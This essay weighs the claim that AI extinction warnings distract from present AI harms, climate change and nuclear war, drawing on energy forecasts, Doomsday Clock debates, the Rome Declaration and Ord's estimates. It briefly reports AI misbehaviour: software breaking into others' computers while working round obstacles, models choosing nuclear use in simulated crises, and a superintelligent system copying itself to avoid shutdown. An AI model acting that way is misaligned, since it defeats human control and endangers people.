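Hattiangadi and colleagues are right about who was responsible, and Bender and her co-authors made much the same point about builders and their artefacts in 2023. But a machine can do harm without intentions. Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves describe a company losing control of software that kept trying ways round obstacles until it broke into other people's computers. AI safety advocates fear the same thing from more capable systems. A system that can hack does more damage when it misreads its task than a vacuum cleaner that leaves a floor dirty.

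Hattiangadi and colleagues ask for more precision about AGI risk than about climate change. They call climate change an existential risk because the world could pass a tipping point into catastrophic, irreversible warming, though scientists cannot say exactly where such tipping points lie or whether humanity would survive the result. They reasonably see this uncertainty as a reason for caution, yet they dismiss the danger from AGI because it is uncertain.

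### What the data centres burn

The complaint about pollution does not depend on a forecast about AGI. Luccioni led a study of Bloom, an open language model that a thousand researchers built together. Training it used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide. She said that training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, had emitted 20 times as much. GPT-3's total is still only about what 35 Americans emit in a year. She was more worried that companies were putting ever larger models into phones, search engines and fridges without disclosing the environmental impact. In her research, replacing a small model with a large one produced 14 times as much carbon for the same task.

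Since then, attention has moved from single models to the whole industry. In *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, or just under 3%. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half a percent of the total from burning fuel, and expected them to rise to 300 million tonnes by 2035. These figures cover all data centres, including those not used for AI. The agency made its forecast before much of the recent construction, so it may prove too low.

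Critics' figures are often close to these but sound larger. Hattiangadi and colleagues, citing the United Nations University, write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. The agency forecasts a similar percentage of electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy people use, so its figure is less than 1% of all energy. Hao quotes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the industry will need to add two to six times California's energy consumption within five years. The agency's forecast implies growth of about twice California's electricity use, which is at the bottom of that range.

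They also disagree about where the electricity will come from. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra demand because low-carbon power is arriving late, while the agency expected renewables to supply about half of it. Neither forecast is much use for judging the effects on a particular town. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a supercomputer with gas turbines, which Hao says pump thousands of tons of pollutants into working-class communities that had already lacked clean air for decades.

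Naomi Klein, a writer and professor of climate justice, is less concerned with this year's emissions than with how the new demand helps the fossil fuel industry. In *Reframing Impact*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Klein (2026) said that oil and gas companies had been panicking because solar power had become cheaper than gas, and that data centres then gave them a new market. She said President Trump can repeal climate rules but cannot create customers for these companies, as AI has done. She added that Canada had built facilities to export liquefied gas, had found Asian buyers less interested than it had hoped, and was now talking about using the gas for data centres.

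If Klein is right, half a percent understates the problem, because a gas plant built for a data centre may run for 30 years. In KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, the economist Meghan Busse treats it as an open question whether demand for AI is locking in decades of fossil fuel use or speeding up investment in clean energy. It may be doing both in different places.

None of this shows that warnings of extinction hide the pollution. In *AI Will Only Intensify Climate Change. The Tech Moguls Don’t Care*, Cole (2025) accuses technology billionaires of indifference to the environmental damage, which is a different charge. Klein does not discuss extinction. By autumn 2026, opposition to data centres had become a mass movement, even as the warnings were louder than ever. Anyone who wants fewer data centres for climate reasons also has a reason to welcome a slowdown in AI, whoever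 asks for it. Some opponents of data centres have worked with AI safety advocates.

### The promise of a machine that fixes the climate

AI executives also make hopeful forecasts. Hattiangadi and colleagues note that in his September 2026 call for a slowdown, Amodei raised the prospect of a beneficial AGI that would solve the climate crisis. Hao says Altman describes AGI to Congress as a magic wand for climate change and cancer, to chief executives as a worker they can buy as a service instead of hiring people, and to consumers as a friend.

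She calls it a huge gamble to accept certain damage now in return for a technology that may never arrive. She asks how long people should wait, and points out that those who decide are not the ones breathing the exhaust from the turbines. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a United Nations report's projection that warming will pass the Paris agreement's 1.5-degree target and could reach 2.8 degrees by the end of the century. For even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe, they write, the world must cut emissions by 18% before 2030. An AGI that arrived in 2040 would come too late to help meet that deadline.

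Superintelligence might not help much with climate change even if it came in time. It could design cheaper batteries, but governments would still have to close coal plants. Hinton's remark about carbon supports the critics here, because people already know they should stop burning it.

Klein and Hao both accept that some AI helps the climate. Hao praises Climate Change AI, a non-profit whose researchers list uses such as forecasting the weather, fitting wind and solar power into the grid, and cutting the energy that buildings use. She says the methods are about ten years old and unrelated to the giant models behind chatbots. The International Energy Agency thought that if existing uses of AI spread widely, they could save far more carbon than data centres emit, though far less than the world needs to save. It also saw little momentum towards this.

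Klein goes further and says "We can't do both". In her view, people will either get off fossil fuels in time or cover the world in data centres "in order to summon a digital god". The official forecasts don't support so stark a choice. They put data centres at about 3% of the world's electricity use, and a world that could clean up the other 97% could probably clean up that share too. The conflict is sharper where a new data centre takes clean power that would have replaced a coal plant.

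This is a strong argument against anyone who says that AI's emissions do not matter because AI will save the climate. It counts against the warnings about AI only because some of the same executives make both claims. Someone who thinks AGI is far off should dismiss both the promise and the danger, while someone who thinks it is near may hope it will help the climate but cannot also dismiss the danger as science fiction.

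### Environmentalists who fear both

McKibben still regards the greenhouse effect as "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but he wrote in October 2026 that it was not the only one. He listed pollution from data centres, their demand for clean electricity and AI's threat to jobs. He also cited the "serious people", many of them from the leading laboratories, who think AI has a real chance of killing most or all of humanity. He thought these were good reasons to "pull the plug" on AI while people still can. His position shows that someone can put climate first without treating AI risk as a distraction.

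Other climate advocates find the debate over AI risk familiar from their own work. Alex Steffen, who writes about the future of the climate, sees the same pattern in both crises in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026): risks grow rapidly out of sight, politicians deny them and stall, and then people suddenly recognize how much has changed. He also says the crises differ in that some people in AI seem to gain from describing the worst outcomes, whereas no oil company in 1972 boasted that its product would melt the ice caps. *Notes from the other existential risk* comes from a writer who had spent most of a career getting people to care about climate change and was surprised to find the debates about AI safety so familiar. The newsletter offers AI safety advocates five lessons that the climate movement learned the hard way, and warns that they may have less time to learn them.

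Bradbrook thinks the threats from AI and climate change have the same cause. When she asked which was more important, she answered "Neither". She blamed both on what she calls "Colonialist Modernity", a system that pursues growth and profit at the expense of life. She also calls that system an artificial intelligence that is already destroying the earth.

She was also deeply suspicious of some of the people giving the warnings. She described a script in which powerful people spread panic about AI, present technology as the answer and then ask for a pause so that they can get rules that suit them. She asked whether activists were supposed to "campaign on behalf of billionaires". Yet she wrote that the demand to pause AGI until people understand and can manage its risks was "of course sensible".

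Klein's diagnosis explains more about why companies race to build AI than about how to make it safe. A government laboratory with no shareholders could also lose control of a dangerous system, and few people expect to replace the world's economic system within ten years. Klein also names a narrower common cause, the "arms race" in which companies and countries duplicate one another's data centres while pursuing the same prize. AI safety advocates also blame a race, because it leaves little time for caution. If the competitors slowed down, they would probably burn less gas and have more time to test what they build.

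### One "hoax" or two

By October 2026, AI had displaced climate change in the headlines. In *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (The Star, 2026), Chico Harlan described both threats as frightening and caused by humans, and wrote that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". This does not prove that people had come to care less about the climate. Researchers have tested whether another sudden threat, COVID-19, had that effect.

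Some people reject warnings about both climate change and AI. In September 2026, just before New York's annual Climate Week, President Trump called concerns about global warming and AI a "hoax" (Gearino, 2026, *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, Inside Climate News). The next month Watts Up With That?, a website known for its scepticism about climate change, published a guest essay that blamed a charity movement for much of the alarm about AI and called it "crazy" to fund a push for global governance of AI.

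Neither Trump nor the essayist was asking people to worry about the climate instead of AI. A listener who thinks climate scientists exaggerate may become less willing to believe in AI risk when Hassabis compares it to the climate crisis. The same comparison may persuade someone who trusts climate scientists, unless she takes it to mean that her own cause matters less.

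## The nuclear case: a disputed comparison and a shared danger

The 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, and some people who had worked on nuclear weapons objected to the comparison. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people" and called its claim about extinction "BS". She tweeted that the "real, existing risks" were global warming and nuclear weapons, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

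Three years later, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met at the Pope's summer residence and declared the AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one. Nuclear specialists had disagreed about AI from the start, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. Many of those who took up the subject feared that AI would help cause a nuclear war, which was a different fear from the one in the statement.

### The known route to catastrophe

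Nine countries together have about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026). Starting a nuclear war would require no new technology. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the board that sets the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in early 2026 that such a war could happen within the next hour, and that several leaders could each start one alone.

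Scientists can also describe how a nuclear war would kill people. An essay from AI and Faith lists blast, fire and radiation, then fallout, and finally nuclear winter, in which smoke high in the atmosphere blocks the sun. The cooling would begin within weeks and peak two or three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*. One 2022 estimate is that food shortages after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Nobody can describe extinction by AI in comparable detail. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer (2025) wrote that to him, as a scientist at the research organisation RAND, pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

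Nuclear war remains a danger, though many people think of it as a thing of the past. The world once had more than 70,000 warheads, and the Doomsday Clock stood at a reassuring 17 minutes to midnight as the Cold War ended, but the old arms-control agreements have since collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate*, Nordhaus and Lynas (2025) wrote that politicians and philanthropists should have "no higher priority" than reducing this threat.

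A group of disarmament advocates made the distraction claim outright in CounterPunch's *End the Insanity* (2023). They were annoyed by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's line that "Nukes don't make stronger nukes", whereas AIs make stronger AIs. They replied that nuclear weapons don't need to get stronger, because a fraction of today's arsenal "would be endgame". They thought fascination with a new technology blinds people to a familiar one. They also thought people were so concerned about climate change that they overlooked war. Climate campaigners who call AI a distraction may therefore hear disarmament campaigners make the same complaint about climate change.

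As with climate change, the better-understood danger is not necessarily the more likely one. In early 1938 no physicist could have described a working atomic bomb, but seven years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. How nuclear war could lead to extinction is also less certain than how the weapons work. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, expect a nuclear war to cause milder cooling than most university scientists do. Rutgers' *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* acknowledges that nobody is sure how fires would spread in modern cities or how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate. Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor, told Salon that a few people might survive a full-scale war, although civilization would not.

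The nuclear objection, unlike the social-justice one, accepts that existential threats should come first. Raji asked why a harm had to be existential to matter. Mecklin said in a 2022 interview quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review that unless such threats come first, "there won't be a civilization" in which to deal with the rest. AI safety advocates make the same argument. They and the nuclear sceptics disagree about whether AI is such a threat, and better evidence about AI could in principle settle that.

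A critic of AI risk can also treat the nuclear danger as real without wanting more done about it. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe and dismisses such fears about AI as "nonsense". But he adds that disarmament has already reduced the nuclear risk, and he worries mainly that frightened governments will regulate AI too much.

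### Nuclear winter as the better comparison

In February 2024, the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the *Bulletin*'s *Today's AI Threat* that AI needed an urgent response, but that the signatories had picked the wrong part of nuclear history. They said the statement relied on the early Cold War idea of the nuclear threat as one sudden, overwhelming blow. Scientists later learned that the slower effects of nuclear war on climate and food might kill more people than the bombs.

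Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack proposed thinking of AI in this second way, as a disruption that spreads through global systems in ways that are hard to predict. They thought it had already begun, with AI-generated disinformation sowing distrust, algorithms polarizing people, and fake images and videos weakening the shared sense of reality that democracies need.

They also thought the older idea was dangerous in itself, because "all-or-nothing thinking" had driven some of the worst behaviour in the arms race. A government that believes second place means annihilation will take great risks to come first. A year later, a deterrence plan that Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety helped to devise partly confirmed this worry. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States should make clear that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilizing AI project, and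 should treat AI chips "more like uranium". The plan is meant to prevent escalation, but such a threat could start a war if one side misread what the other was building.

If Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are right, governments need to guard against a single moment of AI takeover and also make elections, power grids and public health resilient enough that trouble in one does not bring down the others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes directly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. On the accumulative account, fighting disinformation also reduces existential risk, so there is much less reason to argue over which of the two deserves attention.

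The comparison has weaknesses. Nuclear winter follows from a nuclear war, so it too starts with a sudden disaster that governments can try to prevent. Climate scientists can also calculate, at least roughly, how a given amount of smoke would affect harvests, but nobody can do the same for the damage a given number of deepfakes would do to a country. And evidence that AI does gradual damage is not evidence against a sudden loss of control, since both could happen.

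Other specialists asked whether the methods that restrained nuclear weapons would work for AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) saw one useful similarity: bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and advanced AI needs specialized chips that few countries can make. But they thought the differences outweighed it. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors are hard to smuggle, but anyone can copy an AI model once a company has released it.

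Klyman and Piliero therefore preferred rules about behaviour to containment. They cited the agreement that American and Soviet warships would avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, and suggested that countries could similarly notify one another of AI accidents or large training runs. They also noted that the United States had shared technology with the Soviet Union for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that scholars often use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as learning what will not work for AI. So a person can reject the claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still learn from the history of arms control.

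### What the Doomsday Clock leaves out

In the same month as Rofer's tweet, *Newsweek* published "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", an article co-written by Rachel Bronson, the chief executive of the *Bulletin*. Mecklin mentioned the article in June 2023 as an example of how much the *Bulletin*'s staff and contributors disagreed. He told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that experts differed over whether and how soon machine superintelligence would exist, and that the board that sets the Doomsday Clock had discussed those differences.

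In February 2024, Bronson sounded more doubtful than her headline. In a recording that Shapira later played to Holz, she said the *Bulletin* had recognized something familiar in AI leaders who were having "their Oppenheimer moment" and had decided to listen, but "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". A month before her remarks, *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024), also in the *Bulletin*, had listed artificial superintelligence with asteroids and engineered pathogens as possible threats to humanity's existence.

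In January 2023, before the public warnings about AI, the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the Doomsday Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, largely because of the war in Ukraine. It left the clock there in January 2024 and discussed the warnings for the first time, in *A moment of historic danger* (2024). The board called existential risk from AI "highly contested" and reported the view that such talk distracts from immediate dangers. The board itself argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to something in the physical world, so if somebody connected ChatGPT to the nuclear button, the existential threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

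This is a strange way to assign blame. If a drunk man drives into a crowd, the car kills people, but the danger came from putting him at the wheel. Holz gave Shapira a similar example in 2026, in which an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons hallucinates and ends civilization. Holz asked whether that would be "because of nuclear weapons" or "because of AI", and did not think the answer mattered much.

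In January 2025 the Doomsday Clock moved to 89 seconds to midnight. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) reports that Herb Lin, a board member, asked how far AI should support decisions about nuclear weapons even if a human always makes the final one. He also warned about autonomous weapons and AI's effect on public information.

A year later the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The *Bulletin*'s *Disruptive technologies* (2026) described the dangers of AI-aided pathogens, disinformation and the use of AI in military command. The board was especially concerned that officers might come to depend on systems whose reasoning they could not inspect. The paper did not discuss people losing control of AI. The main statement, the *Bulletin*'s *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), mentioned "the potential threat of artificial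 intelligence" among other "apocalyptic dangers" and criticized the Trump administration for revoking an order on AI safety. But its requests to governments about AI concerned only biological threats and military uses, particularly nuclear command.

The board's chair, Holz, believes in the danger of rogue AI, though a reader could easily conclude that the board did not. When Shapira pressed him, he put the chance of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI by 2050 at around 10 or 20%, with great uncertainty. He said the board discussed the problem and that it was one reason for their growing concern about AI, though "we may not explicitly list it". He explained that the board mostly judges what has happened in the past year and has to express everything in one number. Nuclear danger is clear enough for that, he said, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI.

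That is a reasonable way to run the clock, and Holz's colleagues may not share his estimate. But the omission probably affects how the public sees the risk. Mecklin says the clock reaches between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of people. Few of them will have heard Holz's interview, and an endorsement from an organization founded by Manhattan Project scientists would be hard to dismiss as marketing by software companies.

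### The appeal from Rome

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Their declaration (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025) listed AI among the subjects that countries should talk more about with each other. The next assembly, held in July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, had AI in its title. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mecklin moderated a panel there that included Tristan Harris, whose remark about stronger nukes had annoyed the disarmament advocates in 2023.

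Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration. It warns that "in the midst of a worsening nuclear arms race ..." It calls for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. It also asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible, and says nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and halt them.

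AI safety advocates had been asking for the last two of these measures, but the reasons in the preamble are more mixed. The participants say that AI leaves less time for judgement in a crisis, helps hackers attack vital infrastructure, and destroys the trust that negotiators need. Most of these effects could make nuclear war more likely, so "equally dangerous" does not mean that the laureates had come to expect a rogue AI to cause human extinction.

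The organizers also differed in what they stressed. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which helped initiate the assembly, announced the result under the headline *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons*, and added "Noting Risks of AI Integration". Pugwash, a scientists' organization working on disarmament since the 1950s, wrote in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) that AI and nuclear weapons together create "new existential risks".

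Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington and spoke at the assembly, went further that September in an editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Kimball (2026) called AI and nuclear war "two existential challenges" that governments could no longer understand or govern separately. He wrote that in a crisis, an AI system could give a commander a list of military responses that omits the creative ones. Under stress, the commander might trust the system over his own judgement, although such systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Autonomous weapons might also strike a site connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply.

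Nuclear-armed states broadly accept that a human should authorize any launch. Kimball thinks this principle is necessary but too vague, because the states have not agreed on what it means or how to verify it. He proposed a binding commitment, technical "firebreaks" to stop AI from escalating a conflict, regular reports on military uses of AI, and independent audits. He also wanted countries to abandon plans for immediate retaliation and declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

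Arms controllers wanted those last two steps long before ChatGPT, and they would make the world safer even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. AI has given Kimball a new argument for them, at a time when Mecklin complains that the anti-nuclear movement cannot get the public's attention. The distraction claim predicts the opposite. In November 2023 Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, complained that the new initiatives on AI safety barely mentioned nuclear weapons. Parke (2023) also saw those initiatives as an opportunity to reduce the nuclear danger, and the Rome participants took it.

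### Whether a machine would start the war

Some experts think this alliance has formed around the wrong fear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) responds to a much-publicized study from King's College London, in which language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. The article argues that no government will give a model that power, because presidents and dictators alike are too sure of their own judgement to hand over so important a decision. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in 2024. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

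Armies have little to gain from giving AI control of nuclear weapons. They need AI to track thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, whereas nuclear planners usually choose large targets in advance. According to the article, the real dangers are an arms race that makes each side feel less secure, deception and miscalculation, and weapons that leave people less time to think. A leader might have 15 to 30 minutes to respond to an ordinary missile attack, but under ten if the missile can steer around sensors and defences. The article recommends regulating those missiles before addressing AI control of nuclear launches.

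The article's argument about delegation is convincing, and much of the rest agrees with Kimball, who also worries about speed and misjudgement. It differs from him on advice, holding that no leader would blindly follow a machine's recommendation. But a president who ignores recommendations still relies on someone's report of whether missiles are coming, and AI may have filtered that report. The head of US Strategic Command has said that AI could become part of the systems that support nuclear decisions.

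AI could also destabilize deterrence without being part of the nuclear command system. Nuclear powers feel safe partly because no enemy can find all their submarines and mobile missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence might find them, which would make a surprise attack more tempting and every nuclear power more nervous. The fear behind the 2023 extinction statement is a separate one. Withholding the launch codes from a machine offers a government little protection if the machine acts without permission or does its damage with something other than nuclear weapons.

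### Grants for nuclear and AI work

Disarmament groups depend on a small number of foundations, so if concern about AI had harmed nuclear work, the harm would probably show up in those foundations' grants. Nobody seems to have documented grants moving from one cause to the other. The field's best-known loss of funding came before the warnings, when the MacArthur Foundation, one of its largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it would stop making nuclear grants.

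Some people have urged donors to switch from nuclear risk to AI. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, a contractor for a non-profit that plans how to feed people after disasters calculated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about one in 170 billion, and concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should focus on AI. A reply to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this misses most of the danger, because a nuclear war might leave survivors but wreck international cooperation and release biological weapons, so that something else caused extinction. Disarmament groups still have reason to fear the calculation, because a donor who counts only extinction could treat five billion deaths as a minor concern.

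Groups concerned with AI risk have also funded nuclear research. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, has awarded over $4 million for research on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, and it campaigns against putting AI into nuclear controls. In May 2026 the institute and the Federation of American Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, published the *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book*. AI Frontiers lists the institute, Anthropic and the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy among those that have funded research on AI and nuclear war. It is hard to say whether such grants take money from nuclear work or add to it.

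Mecklin blames other rivals for the anti-nuclear movement's weakness. In June 2026, shortly before retiring, he told Salon that the movement needed better activists and that the money behind weapons programmes was "vast" compared with the movement's. The nine nuclear-armed countries spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025.

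## How AI safety advocates replied

Disarmament groups feared for their grants, climate campaigners for their place in the headlines, and AI ethics advocates for lawmakers' time. All of them were making the distraction claim, which works only if three things are true:

- Attention, money and political effort are limited.
- Whatever goes to extinction by AI comes out of the more deserving problem, rather than out of sports coverage or tax cuts.
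- That problem really does deserve it more.

Few AI safety advocates deny that attention is limited. They dispute the other two premises instead. Some say the causes hardly compete, while others say they do and that AI should come first.

### Whether the concerns compete

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used philosophical analysis to test the claim that talk of existential risk does damage. Most of them work at European universities, though Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. They listed the ways critics said this damage occurs: the talk brings hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. For each, they asked whether it had happened,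 whether the talk had caused it, and whether it took anything away from efforts to address present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim was "largely unsupported". They acknowledged that investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were also prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives had dominated debates about their own industries too, usually by playing the dangers down.

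That is weaker than showing it to be false. Their version of the claim also assumes more than it needs to. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence cannot spend it on other issues, whether or not anyone invests more in chatbots as a result. They also considered only the present harms of AI, so their conclusion does not cover climate change or nuclear weapons.

Safety advocates often reply that worries about AI reinforce one another, because someone who learns of one danger from a technology is more likely to believe in another. Häggström illustrates how attention to extinction could either reduce or increase coverage of present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI's effects on society, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. If the number on extinction rises to 50 and the total stays at 100, the number on present harms falls to 50. If alarm about extinction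 raises the total to 150, the number on present harms rises to 100. Häggström calls this an empirical question, and thought in 2024 that it was too early for anyone to be certain of the answer.

Attention to one problem is more likely to increase attention to another when the two share a subject. A reader alarmed by AI may go on to read about wrongful arrests involving AI, but has no particular reason to read about sea walls. The reply that public attention can grow is therefore stronger against AI ethics advocates than against climate or nuclear campaigners. It is weak against anyone who depends on a fixed budget, such as a disarmament group whose main donor has just become interested in AI.

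Some AI safety advocates doubt that the quarrel is about attention, since people rarely complain that health care distracts from climate change. They suspect that two groups are competing for credibility. If governments act on extinction risk, the people who warned of it gain credibility, and so do their other opinions, while those who called it a fantasy lose credibility. Whittaker's anger that the public ignored women of colour and then listened to Hinton fits this account. So does Häggström's finding that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics advocates.

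A simpler explanation is that critics call existential risk from AI a distraction because they don't believe it is real. Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A critic who holds that view and is asked about the risk in every interview will say that it distracts from real harms. If she is right about the risk, she is also right that it is a distraction, whatever she thinks of the people who warn about it. Häggström accepts that if the risk is a ghost story, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, so the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. Neither the critics' motives nor the executives' can settle that question.

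### The same rules for both

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, answered the objection in his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He called it "a very important point" but denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present and future harms. He asked whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change was already causing droughts. He also thought the publicity about extinction had sped up political discussion of regulation, and so had done more to help address present harms than any earlier effort. Regulators need audits, oversight and tests for harm to deal with both biased and dangerous models.

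Some people asked Yoshua Bengio to stop talking about AI catastrophe because, they said, it crowded out other discussions. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replied in July 2024 that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that it would be odd to ask someone to stop discussing climate change for the sake of discussions about child labour. He thought everyone who wanted effective regulation should unite against the technology lobby, which benefits from their infighting. He would have understood the request if the people making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible.

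Some rules serve both purposes. A law that protects whistleblowers in AI companies would help an engineer who finds racial bias as much as one who finds that a model can design a virus. But a duty to test the most powerful new models before release would serve only one. It would not have helped Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested based on a face match, because face-matching software is not that kind of model. Swoboda and colleagues give a technical example: removing bias and abuse from training data may make a chatbot fairer without making a future system any easier to control.

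Critics can also use this reply to argue for putting present harms first. If the same rules serve both ends, lawmakers could write them for present harms and protect against extinction without further effort. The coalition that wrote to Gina Raimondo in 2024 took a similar position when it insisted that work on theoretical risks begin with existing ones. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten everyone only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and society already has good reasons to restrain such people, so it need not devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover.

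AI safety advocates answer that nobody can tell which human failings matter most without studying the extreme scenarios. They also point out that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent system. A police department can learn from a wrongful arrest and write a better policy, but this kind of learning is no use if humanity cannot recover from its first serious mistake.

### "Big bang, low bar"

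Other advocates accept that problems compete for attention and argue that extinction deserves some of it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) returned to the *Nature* editorial he had already criticized with Connelly. He offered his title as a slogan for the principle behind their reply, that worse disasters deserve attention even when they are less likely.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and in 1986 the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

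Price also thought that people who wanted to set AI risk aside needed a far stronger case than people who wanted it investigated. Criminal courts require more proof from the prosecution than from the defence because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and he reasoned that wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone would be worse still.

One objection is that if even a tiny chance of disaster justifies action, anyone could demand action by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward. Price replied that people have to rely on experts to separate plausible disasters from invented ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Bengio made the same reply, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would do harm on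 the scale of extinction.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments should ignore AI risk, but it doesn't settle how much they should spend on it. Nuclear winter and extreme warming also meet a low threshold for attention, and a government cannot give each of them most of its budget. Price wanted people to care about both present and future risks, and did not ask for spending on that scale. He called the polarization between the two camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

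A critic might also accept that AI could become dangerous but argue that the problem can wait. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues replied that a superintelligent system would expect this and copy itself elsewhere first. They thought the best time to stop such a system was before anyone built it, which requires people to recognize the danger early and cooperate. Bengio added that treaties and regulators take years or decades to set up, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may act too late.

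### A ranking with Ord's estimates

Deciding how much attention each danger deserves requires estimating its probability, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020). His best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which he restated in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI with goals that conflict with people's), 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put nuclear war so low partly because nobody had shown how an all-out war with current arsenals could kill everyone.

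On these figures, the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. Ord warned in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI is still about 11 times as great. The ranking therefore holds for errors of the size Ord allowed for, though not for much larger ones.

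If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, which simplifies Ord's definition, his 1-in-10 estimate for AI would mean 800 million expected deaths, and his 1-in-1,000 estimates for nuclear war and climate change would mean 8 million each. If a critic persuaded Ord to cut his AI estimate a hundredfold, the three risks would be equal.

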